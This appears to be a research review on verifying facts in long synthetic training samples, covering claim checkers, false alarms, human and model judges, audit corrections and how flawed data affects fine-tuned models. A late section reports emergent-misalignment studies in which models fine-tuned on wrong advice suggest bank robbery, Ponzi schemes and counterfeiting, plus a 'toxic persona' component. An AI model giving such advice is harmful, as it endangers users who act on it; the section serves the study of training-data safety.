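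The full version of ElementCheck saves work by checking simple sentences whole. It maps which people, places and things each sentence connects. If the connections form a long chain or separate groups, it checks them one by one, then rewrites the uncertain parts as claims and searches again.

Wang and colleagues compared it with other methods using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported sentences that a method accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it flags. Accepting everything would score 50 percent. All the methods in the table used GPT-4o-mini. The first three columns of figures are averages per response:

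| Method | Claims or sentences checked | Model calls | Searches | Sentences with a verdict | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94 | 125 | 94 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 34 | 45 | 34 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| FastFact | 17 | 23 | 5 | 44.1% | 59.1% |
| ElementCheck | 18 | 26 | 21 | 80.9% | 64.8% |

FastFact uses the fewest resources, but it gave a verdict on fewer than half of the sentences. Its search figure counts calls to a service that retrieves full pages. On a shared set of sentences, ElementCheck and VeriScore separated supported from unsupported sentences about equally well, so ElementCheck's main advantage is that it needs fewer calls and searches. With a larger model, Qwen3-235B, ElementCheck gave a verdict on 94 percent of sentences, and its balanced accuracy rose to 70 percent.

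Giving the simplified version 20 search results instead of 10 reduced the share of unsupported sentences it caught from 16 to 11 percent. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates or distracting material. A stronger verifier or a second look at doubtful claims is probably a better use of money than more search results.

### False alarms in long samples

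A simple way to combine verdicts is to reject a sample if the verifier flags any of its claims. Both Lu and colleagues and Magomere and colleagues use this rule for short passages, where it makes sense because a passage with a false part is not fully true. In a long sample, however, false alarms accumulate just as errors do. If the verifier wrongly flags 5 percent of true claims, independently, it flags at least one claim in 40 percent of fully correct samples with 10 claims and in 95 percent of those with 60. To reject no more than 5 percent of correct 60-claim samples, it could wrongly flag only about one true claim in 1,170. ElementCheck with GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged far more, 13.5 percent of supported sentences. If these false alarms were independent, 93 percent of correct samples with 18 sentences would get at least one. False alarms often share a cause, such as a missing source,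 so the real share would be lower, but probably still too high for this rule.

False alarms can also make long samples look worse than they are. Even if every sample in a dataset were correct, the share with at least one flag would rise with length. A team that compares samples of different lengths using only a verifier's flags could wrongly conclude that it needs a length cut-off rather than a better verifier.

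The fewer false claims a dataset contains, the larger the share of a verifier's flags that are false alarms. The invented dataset has about 175,000 claims, of which about 755 are false. A verifier that catches 80 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones would produce about 600 correct flags and 8,700 false alarms, so about one flag in 15 would point to a real error.

Rejecting samples by the share of flagged claims works better. The table applies two rules to samples with 60 claims, using the same verifier:

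| False claims in the sample | Rejected if any claim is flagged | Rejected if more than 10% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 3% |
| 1 | 99% | 6% |
| 6 | Almost 100% | 70% |
| 12 | Almost 100% | More than 99% |

The share rule keeps nearly all the correct samples and rejects nearly all the very bad ones, but it also keeps 94 percent of samples with one false claim. This may be acceptable if the false claim is a date in a biography, but not if it is a dose. The same threshold also rejects more of the correct samples when they are short. In a sample with 10 claims, two false alarms are enough for rejection, and about 9 percent of correct samples of that length have at least two. A team should set a separate threshold for each length band, and should first remove repeated and trivial claims because they dilute the share.

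A severity rule considers which claims the verifier flagged. Niwa and colleagues labeled claims as main if they directly answered the question, supplementary if they added related information, and irrelevant if they did neither. If the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, a claim about the call fee is main and a claim about later hospital charges is supplementary. About a quarter of the 1,913 claims were main. Among claims with a clear verdict, 22 percent of the main claims and 22 percent of the supplementary claims were false.

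All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on main claims than on supplementary ones, so a severity rule relies on the verifier where it is weakest. The rule also leaves many false alarms. If 15 of a sample's 60 claims are main claims and the verifier wrongly flags 5 percent of true claims, 54 percent of correct samples will have a flag on a main claim. The rule is more useful for choosing which flags to recheck than for rejecting samples automatically.

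### An audit of 606 flags

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured how often flags were right. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the claims against passages from the guidelines. The researchers tried four ways of retrieving passages and ran each three times. They then reviewed all 606 flags from the first round of checking by hand, and a physician confirmed the claims they judged to be false:

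| What the flag pointed to | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim | 284 | 47% |
| A correct claim that the verifier misjudged | 235 | 39% |
| A claim correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| A claim from a different version of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

Many flags concerned the same claim in different runs. When each claim is counted once, only 59 of the 160 flagged claims (37 percent) were false. Amatya and colleagues found a similar weakness in VeriScore. Among claims on which two human annotators agreed with each other, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of those it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected.

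Flags that recur across retrieval methods are more reliable. In the cardiology audit, 56 percent of claims flagged with all four methods were false, compared with 26 percent of those flagged with only one. Rechecking the flags also helps. When GPT-5.4 rechecked the 606 flags using the same passages, it upheld 383, of which 234 pointed to false claims. Keeping only the upheld flags would raise the share of correct flags from 47 to 61 percent but would lose 50 of the 284 correct ones.

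Repeating the check also finds more errors. A single run caught 36 to 41 percent of the 59 false claims, while three runs together caught 71 to 80 percent. These figures overstate the share of all false claims caught, because the 59 include only those that at least one run flagged.

To estimate how many errors the verifier had missed, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. The results imply that 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95 percent interval of 0.7 to 6.7 percent. Across all 14,274 accepted claims, that is about 450 errors, more than the 284 the verifier caught, but the interval runs from 95 to 963. All five errors the physician found were small changes to a rule or threshold, such as a heart rate of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. A team that checks only flagged claims will miss errors like these, so it should also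 review a random sample of accepted claims.

The pipeline rewrote flagged claims automatically, which fixed most of the false ones but introduced errors into some correct ones. The rewriting caused 17 of the 49 real errors still flagged in the final answers. A team that has software correct its samples should therefore compare the new text with the old before training on it. Checking and correcting one answer cost about 1.7 cents per run, so three runs on 10,000 answers of this length would cost about $500.

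### Checks that need no outside source

A team can also look for claims that the teacher model doesn't make consistently. It asks the teacher the same question several times and checks whether the new answers support each claim in the original. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many versions of this idea. One of the simplest gives each claim a confidence score equal to

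(1 ÷ *m*) × sum over the *m* new answers of the probability that the answer entails the claim

where a separate model estimates each probability. If four of five new answers clearly state that the Chrysler Building overtook the Eiffel Tower and the fifth does not, the claim scores about 0.8. This simple score did as well as or better than more complicated ones, and scoring claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences.

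Semantic entropy, which *The Illusion of Progress* compared with answer length, can also work claim by claim. The program turns a claim into a question, such as "Which building overtook the Eiffel Tower in 1930?", asks it several times and groups answers with the same meaning. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

−sum over *i* of *p*ᵢ × ln *p*ᵢ

The entropy is zero if all five answers match, and 0.67 if three name the Chrysler Building and two name the Empire State Building. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

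Neither method can catch a falsehood that the teacher repeats every time. The entailment score can also be low for a true detail that the other answers leave out, which is more likely when the prompt allows many responses. The methods are most useful for deciding which claims to check against outside sources.

Semantic entropy is weaker when false claims occur in a row. Chakrabarti, who found that false claims tend to follow one another, also measured semantic entropy on the false claims of four Qwen3 models:

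| Parameters | First false claim | False claims directly after another | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | 28% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | 31% |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | 34% |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | 34% |

The four models also produced almost four times as many later false claims (10,900) as first ones (2,858). A threshold set to catch the first false claim in a run could therefore miss many later ones. The comparison covers only false claims, so it doesn't show how much harder the later ones are to distinguish from true claims. Still, when semantic entropy flags a claim, it makes sense to check the next few claims against outside sources even if their scores are low.

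### What claim-by-claim checking misses

Two passages can contradict each other even if a verifier finds nothing wrong with either. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted contradictions in long documents. One contract capped liability in one section and removed the cap for data breaches in another. In a test on two of the documents, Claude Opus 4.7 found 87.5 percent of the contradictions when it read each document in full, but only 15 percent when five copies of the model each read a different part and the system combined their reviews.

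A claim checker divides the text even more finely. It can still catch a contradiction about the real world if the evidence shows that one of the two claims is false. It can't check fictional details this way, and these are common in alignment data. If a scenario gives a hospital 40 beds at the start and 60 near the end, no outside source can show which number is right.

Having a model read the whole sample is a useful extra check, but it is error-prone. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could tell if any sentence in a document contradicted another, and the model answered correctly about 74 percent of the time.

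True claims can also combine into a false account. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested this with story summaries that a model had rewritten to put the same events in a different order, which changed what seemed to cause what. In one example, a man's violence leads a woman to leave him and later go out with someone else. When the outing comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence. FActScore had an AUROC of 0.50 at distinguishing the accurate summaries from the reordered ones, no better than guessing. The best existing method, which used GPT-4o-mini to compare each whole summary with its source, scored 0.64. A new method that also checked the order of events beat the other claim-based methods by more than eight points.

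Software can miss faulty reasoning for a similar reason. A sample might correctly state that a city's population grew and that its crime rate fell, then conclude that the growth reduced crime. If the splitter drops the causal link, the verifier receives only two true claims. A splitter that preserves such links, like the one by Magomere and colleagues, at least gives the verifier a causal claim to check.

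Misleading omissions leave no claim to check. A sample about a scholarship can describe the award correctly without mentioning that it closed last year. A model that reads the whole text may also miss the omission. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested open models on news previews that misled by leaving something out, and the models often failed to detect the omission even with the full context. For samples where an omission could do harm, a team can list in advance what a complete answer must include, such as a deadline or a safety warning, and have the verifier check for each item.

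## What human and model reviewers miss in long samples

After software checks claims, people usually confirm its flags and spot-check the claims it accepted. They are slow and, like the software, they miss errors.

### The time a careful check takes

For their Japanese benchmark, Niwa and colleagues had three professional annotators each judge the same 1,952 claims. This took 294 hours, or three minutes per judgment. At that pace, one reviewer needs three hours for a sample with 60 claims. The 500 longest samples in the invented dataset have 100 claims each, so checking them all would take 2,500 hours, compared with 50 hours just to read them. At the $2.50 per judgment that Niwa and colleagues paid, checking them would cost $125,000.

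A program had already collected up to ten web pages for each claim, so the three minutes did not include searching for sources. The annotators stopped once a page showed whether the claim was true.

How quickly people can check claims depends heavily on the material. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two specialists checked the claims and actions of AI research agents against source pages they had already read, taking 10 to 20 seconds per claim or action. For *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), experts checked AI-written research reports against the scientific literature, and 944 claims took them more than 400 hours, including several rounds of rechecking.

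| Study | Evidence | Time per item | Time for 60 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* | Source pages already read | 10–20 seconds | 10–20 minutes |
| Niwa and colleagues | Up to ten pages supplied | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues | The scientific literature | About 25 minutes | About 25 hours |

If a reviewer finishes a 60-claim sample in 15 minutes without sources at hand, they have probably read it rather than checked it.

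Annotators often agree with one another. The two specialists had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two more annotators relabeled 50 of Niwa and colleagues' claims, all three sets of labels matched on 94 percent. But the new annotators saw the passage behind the original verdict, so the result doesn't show that they would have found the same evidence. Reviewers can also agree because they overlooked the same error.

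### How often people catch a false statement

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested whether the length of a response affects people's ability to notice that it is wrong. They showed 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, each with GPT-5's reasoning and conclusion, and asked whether the response was correct. In seven cases, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning intact. They divided the responses into thirds by length and estimated the chance of a correct judgment:

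| Length of response | When the response was right | When it was wrong | 95% interval when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71% | 25% | 13–42% |
| Medium | 81% | 54% | 36–71% |
| Long | 80% | 31% | 17–49% |

Participants did worse than chance on short and long wrong responses because they tended to accept what they read. The advantage of medium length is less certain. The intervals overlap, and with only seven wrong responses across three groups, one or two easy questions could have produced the difference.

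The effect of length in this experiment is weak evidence of how length affects trained reviewers with sources. The longest response had only 150 words, about a tenth of a long sample in the invented dataset, and the participants judged logic rather than facts. Their tendency to accept a wrong conclusion after plausible reasoning is more likely to apply to trained reviewers.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues studied reviewers much closer to the ones a team would want. They recruited PhD students who had published in the field they were checking and knew that full pay depended on passing a hidden test. The test claims made up a quarter of the material. The researchers made most of them by inserting errors into real sentences from the reports.

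The experts correctly judged 60.8 percent of the 143 test claims. Since 120 of the 143 were false, rejecting every claim would have scored 84 percent. The experts caught between 53 and 73 percent of the false claims, depending on how many of the true claims they judged correctly.

In a pilot for the same study, annotators concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse as they worked through a long report. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues give no figures for this decline, so it suggests that reviewers miss more errors in long samples but can't be used to estimate how many. Annotators were also slower and less accurate when their expertise didn't quite match the topic, for example when a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning checked a report on models that retrieve documents.

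Reviewers who read for overall quality may catch even fewer errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the journal *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found only 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, found that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

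### Grading a whole sample with a language model

A language model can also grade each full sample with a single verdict or score, as in the LLM-jp-4 pipeline. This takes one model call instead of dozens and can detect contradictions and omissions that a claim-by-claim check misses. But the model usually has no outside evidence, and a single score can mix accuracy with style and organization.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared eight judges with human experts on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. Average accuracy was 56 percent, not far above the 50 percent that guessing would give when choosing between two outputs. To study length, they divided each dataset into four equal groups, from shortest to longest, and tested four of the stronger judges without reference answers or grading criteria:

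| Material | Average tokens | Accuracy as length increased |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports with original formatting | 10,131 | Generally fell |
| Scientific surveys | 28,758 | Generally fell |
| Worked solutions, marked right or wrong | 3,053 | Generally fell |
| Research reports in plain text | 18,013 | Highest in the second-shortest group |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | Did not fall, and rose for some judges |
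| Medical reviews | 4,764 | No clear pattern |

The worked solutions come closest to a factual check, because each final answer is either right or wrong. Even with these, length may not cause the decline, because problems with long solutions are probably also harder to judge.

Giving the judges a reference answer raised their average accuracy on the worked solutions from 55 to 82 percent. Judges can do better still when the answer is short. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models 600 questions, each with a model's answer and the verified answer, and the models judged the answers correctly 96.5 percent of the time on average. This figure may be slightly too high because, for 553 of the questions, the researchers treated a verdict as correct if at least 90 percent of the judge designs shared it, so they would have missed a mistake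 that nearly all the judges made.

Judges with similar accuracy can also differ in the mistakes they make, with one leaving more false samples in the dataset and another discarding more sound ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes in which it passes a wrong answer, and found that changing the model shifted it by up to 56 percentage points.

Most long training samples have no verified answer, and their length can hide flaws. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while human reviewers scored it 5.87. Another long response described the wrong streaming technology, and the model scored it 8.85, while human reviewers scored it 5.37.

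Surrounding text can mislead a judge even when the judge has good evidence. Niwa and colleagues gave LLM-jp-4, a small open model, one claim at a time, with the passage that settled it. The model marked 54 percent of the claims as supported, close to the true share. When they added the question and the full response, it marked 93 percent as supported, despite an instruction to judge only the claim. The change affected GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 much less. A team using a small judge should therefore show it each claim without the rest of the sample.

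### Mistakes that judge and teacher share

A model judge relying on memory can't catch a factual error that it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

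Using a judge from a different company helps only a little. After adjusting for accuracy and other factors, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about two percentage points on one leaderboard and seven on another. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even across companies. These percentages come from multiple-choice questions and may not apply exactly to free text, which allows many more wrong answers.

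Kim and colleagues used models as judges, grading other models' answers against the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A strong judge can therefore underestimate a weaker teacher model's error rate.

Grading with a rubric, a list of criteria, gives similar results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different kind of judge. But both kinds of judge tended to grade more harshly than people, so this isn't direct evidence that they overlook the same falsehoods.

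Judge models don't always favor outputs from related models. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), DeepSeek v3.2 scored outputs about 0.12 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash did, whether or not a DeepSeek model had written them. The comparison included only 41 outputs from the related model, DeepSeek R1. It also tested only for favoritism, so both judges could have missed the same errors.

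Checking samples against outside evidence is a better safeguard than using a judge model from a different developer. If the teacher and judge models have both learned the same wrong visa rule, a reviewer can still find the error by checking the government's website.

### Correcting an audit for missed errors

In the audit of the invented dataset, reviewers found 30 flawed samples among 100 long ones and four among 100 short ones. The calculations so far assumed that they found every flawed sample. Suppose instead that they catch 60 percent of flawed long samples and 90 percent of flawed short ones. The real rates are then:

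- long samples: 30% ÷ 0.6 = 50%
- short samples: 4% ÷ 0.9 = 4.4%

The measured gap is 26 points, but the true gap is about 46. This could change the decision about a length cut-off. Based on the measured gap, discarding the long samples breaks even if a sample with an error does 2.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Based on the true gap, it breaks even if the harm and the good are equal.

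Reviewers also flag some sound samples by mistake. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects for both kinds of mistake, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The catch rate is the share of flawed samples that reviewers flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound samples that they flag. The table adds a catch rate of 75 percent for the middle band:

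| Length band | Measured rate | Catch rate | True rate, no false alarms | True rate, 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4% | 90% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| Middle | 12% | 75% | 16.0% | 13.7% |
| Long | 30% | 60% | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| Whole dataset | 6.5% | | 8.5% | 6.3% |

At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel out across the whole dataset, but the measured rates for each band are still wrong. False alarms matter most where errors are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1 percent of items are true cases, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all flags wrong.

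The same paper warns that the correction fails if it uses an average catch rate when some items are harder to judge than others. In this example, assuming no false alarms, applying one catch rate to every band would leave the long samples looking 7.5 times as likely to be flawed as the short ones, when the true ratio is about 11.

The correction works badly with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If a judge flags 20 percent of flawed samples and 15 percent of sound ones, the denominator is 0.05, so a change of one percentage point in the measured rate moves the estimate by 20 percentage points.

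A clean audit is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss errors. If they find nothing wrong in *n* random samples, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 3 ÷ (*n* × catch rate). For 100 long samples and a 60 percent catch rate, the bound is 5 percent, compared with 3 percent if reviewers catch every error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in customer conversations and reported no defects in one set. It concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives no information about the true rate without independent human checks.

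### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The 60 and 90 percent in the example are invented, so a team needs to measure its own catch rates. It can plant known errors in copies of accurate samples, mix the copies into the review and count how many the reviewers find. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues based their planted errors on mistakes that models make, such as invented references, reversed causes and claims stretched beyond their evidence. Altering a true sentence is quick, because the team only has to confirm that the new version is false.

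The team should plant errors in samples of every length band, and near the beginning and end of long samples. It should also include unaltered samples that it has already verified, to measure false alarms. The altered copies must not end up in the training data.

A small test leaves the catch rate very uncertain. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors in long samples, the 95 percent interval for the catch rate is 39 to 78 percent. If the measured error rate is 30 percent, the true rate could be from 38 to 78 percent, before allowing for uncertainty in the 30 percent itself. If reviewers instead find 60 of 100 planted errors, the range for the true error rate narrows to 43 to 60 percent.

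*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include this uncertainty in the final interval. In a test on 164 pairs of review comments, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then simulated the test and the main dataset 10,000 times and calculated a corrected rate each time. The resulting interval reflected the uncertainty in both.

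A sample with several errors is easier to flag than a sample with one, because the reviewer needs to notice only one error. If a reviewer has an independent 40 percent chance of catching each false claim, they flag 40 percent of samples with one false claim and 78 percent of samples with three. A test with one planted error per sample can therefore underestimate the catch rate for long samples with several errors. It can also overestimate the rate if the planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones.

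### Second readers, divided samples and recorded sources

Suppose a batch contains 100 flawed samples and each of two readers finds 60. If they miss errors independently, 36 of the samples they find are the same, and together they find 84. If some errors are hard for everyone to spot, the readers might find 50 of the same samples and only 70 in total.

The second reader should not see the first reader's verdicts. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found that second annotators with slightly different expertise often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

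Software that shows its evidence can help reviewers correct their own mistakes. When the experts in the same study reviewed a fact-checking agent's verdicts and reasons, their accuracy on the test claims rose from 61 to 80 percent. The agent alone scored 73 percent. It led the experts to correct 32 mistakes and misled them on only four claims they had judged correctly. But the experts and the agent were both wrong at first on 16 claims, and the experts corrected none. After two more rounds with stronger agents, accuracy reached 91 percent. The three rounds together took about half as much expert time as the original check.

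Dividing a long sample among several reviewers makes each part short enough to hold a reviewer's attention. But Fukui's test showed that reviewers working this way miss many contradictions between distant passages, so one person should still read the whole sample for consistency while others check the facts in each part. If the team only needs a claim error rate, it can check a random selection of claims from each sample. This is a poor way to clear individual samples, because if one of a sample's 60 claims is false, checking 20 at random will find it only a third of the time.

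Reviewers should also record a source for each verdict so that another reader can check it without repeating the search. Niwa and colleagues' annotators saved the web address and the passage they relied on, and marked the smallest part of a false claim that would have to change to make it true.

When a claim's source is recorded, reviewers can find a mistake years later. One claim in SciFact, a set of scientific claims that researchers use to test fact-checkers, is that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. SciFact labels it true and cites a study that found no convincing link for common variants of the gene. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues reread the study and saw that it didn't support a claim about the whole gene, because a rare variant is known to raise the risk.

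## How errors affect the trained model, and whether to discard, trim or keep flawed samples

No check catches every error, so a team needs to know how much harm the remaining ones do. A sample that is wrong throughout affects the model differently from a long sample with one false claim. True samples can also make a model less accurate if they contain facts it had not learned before fine-tuning.

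### Mixing wrong answers into correct data

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about programming, finance, health and law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, 10 to 90 percent of them incorrect, with obvious errors in some sets and subtle ones in others. After training on mostly obvious errors, the model generated advice for a future parent to put all their money into high-risk stocks. After training on mostly subtle ones, it generated the claim that American patents still go to the first person to invent something, a rule the United States has abandoned.

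A judge model rated each fine-tuned model's answers to new questions as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or dangerous. The table gives the share rated poor or dangerous after training on obvious errors, based on about 100 answers per subject:

| Incorrect training data | Programming | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
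| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% | 56% | 41% |
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 77% | 90% |

These results do not support Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that performance drops dramatically when just 10 percent of the data is incorrect. The share of excellent answers did fall at 10 percent, in finance from 89 to 16 percent, but nearly all the rest were rated good. Errors are an unlikely cause, because the share was still 17 percent when half the training data was wrong. Fine-tuning may instead have taught the model a plainer style than GPT-4o's own. The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, which would have settled the question.

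Subtle errors did less measurable damage. When 75 percent of the data was subtly wrong, 6 percent of finance answers and 10 percent of legal answers were poor or dangerous. However, the judge may have missed some subtle errors.

These results don't show that a dataset with 10 percent wrong answers is safe to use. Finding no bad answers among 100 puts the true rate below about 3 percent, and a broad quality rating can easily miss a wrong date or test score. Hosen's fine-tuned model stated specific falsehoods of the kind found in its training data. Only checking individual claims would reliably find such errors.

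*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared models trained on flawed data with versions trained on clean data, though the models were small and old. To create the flawed data, it replaced some of the correct answers with answers to other questions. When Llama-2-7B had to find answers in a supplied passage, its score for overlap with the right answer was 85.7 after clean training. With 20, 30 and 40 percent wrong answers in the training data, the scores were 79.0, 52.2 and 73.9. The higher score at 40 percent than at 30 suggests that chance strongly affected individual results. In translation from English to French, training with 20 percent wrong answers barely changed the same model's score.

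Typing errors had little effect in the same experiments. However, the researchers put them in the questions and passages, while the wrong answers were in the text that the model learned to produce. The results are therefore only weak evidence about the effect of typing errors in responses.

### How wrong answers can change conduct

Training on wrong answers can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments that trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

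Fine-tuning on wrong advice can also make small models misaligned. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave acceptable responses more than 95 percent of the time before this fine-tuning. Afterward, more than 40 percent of its responses were misaligned.

To find the cause, the researchers who worked with GPT-4o separated its internal activity into components. One component, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. They argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on consistently bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other behavior.

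If this is right, a single false claim in a long sample should affect the model's behavior much less. A malicious or careless adviser is a much better explanation for 6,000 wrong answers than for a biography with 59 true claims and one wrong date.

The mixtures that Ouyang and colleagues tested are consistent with this. They asked the models questions unrelated to the training subject and measured how often the responses were harmful:

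| Incorrect training data | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% |

Models trained on faulty code gave no harmful responses in this test at any level.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict such changes before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on a range of datasets. Some of these combined real training data from Dolci and UltraChat with flawed answers, mixed in at 10, 25 or 50 percent. A language model read part of each dataset and scored how coherently the data pushed toward each of 16 kinds of misconduct. Scores were high when the data showed a consistent trait that a model could adopt, and low when it showed only scattered noise. Each dataset's highest score correlated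 at 0.79 with the number of kinds of misconduct that became more common after training.

This supports the distinction between a pattern of errors and isolated ones, but it doesn't show how many false claims a dataset can safely contain. The flawed answers added to UltraChat flattered the user. Some of those added to Dolci contained invented facts, but the researchers measured the effects with multiple-choice questions about conduct. Removing the UltraChat samples that their method flagged reduced misconduct on the multiple-choice questions in most cases, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

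A team should therefore worry more about errors of one kind repeated across many samples than about the same number of unrelated errors. A model could pick up the habit of inventing official-sounding details, the most common fault in Hosen's data.

### True facts that the model doesn't know

A sample can pass every fact-check and still make the trained model less accurate. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, simple factual questions 20 times each. They classed a fact as known if the model was consistently right and as unknown if it was never right. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other facts it had known before training.

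In the first one or two epochs (passes through the data), the model learned the question-and-answer format and reached 93 percent accuracy on the test facts. As it then memorized the unknown facts, its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high. Larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, followed the same pattern.

| Training method | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on test facts at the end |
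|---|---|---|
| Standard, known and unknown facts | 95% | 78% |
| Self-distillation, known and unknown facts | About 93% or more | 91% |
| Attention layers only, known and unknown facts | 1% | 93% |
| Standard, known facts only | None included | 96% |

Self-distillation adds a penalty when the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues made the copy after one epoch on known facts, then trained the model to minimize

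prediction error on the training data + λ × divergence from the copy's probabilities

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy on the test facts then fell only about 2 points from its peak, although the model learned nearly as many new facts. The third method updates only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freezes the rest of the model. It suits a team that wants to teach a format or a manner without teaching facts.

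The damage seems to come from new subjects resembling ones the model already knows. The researchers taught the model that invented places were in real countries, giving some places names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, and others random identifiers. After 10,000 such facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 points with the identifiers. After a million, it had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and at most four with the identifiers. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents real cities, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can also make it more likely to place Milan in Greece.

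These facts were fictional, so new information can cause this kind of forgetting whether or not it is true. A model trained on a false claim about an obscure person may therefore repeat the claim, and learning it may also impair the model's recall of facts about similar people.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained the model on 15,000 samples from Alpaca, the synthetic instruction dataset. A language model identified the samples that contained facts, and the researchers used these to write test questions. They measured the general quality of responses with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares pairs of responses:

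| Training method | Responses preferred | Accuracy on known facts at the end | Change from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% | |
| Standard | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

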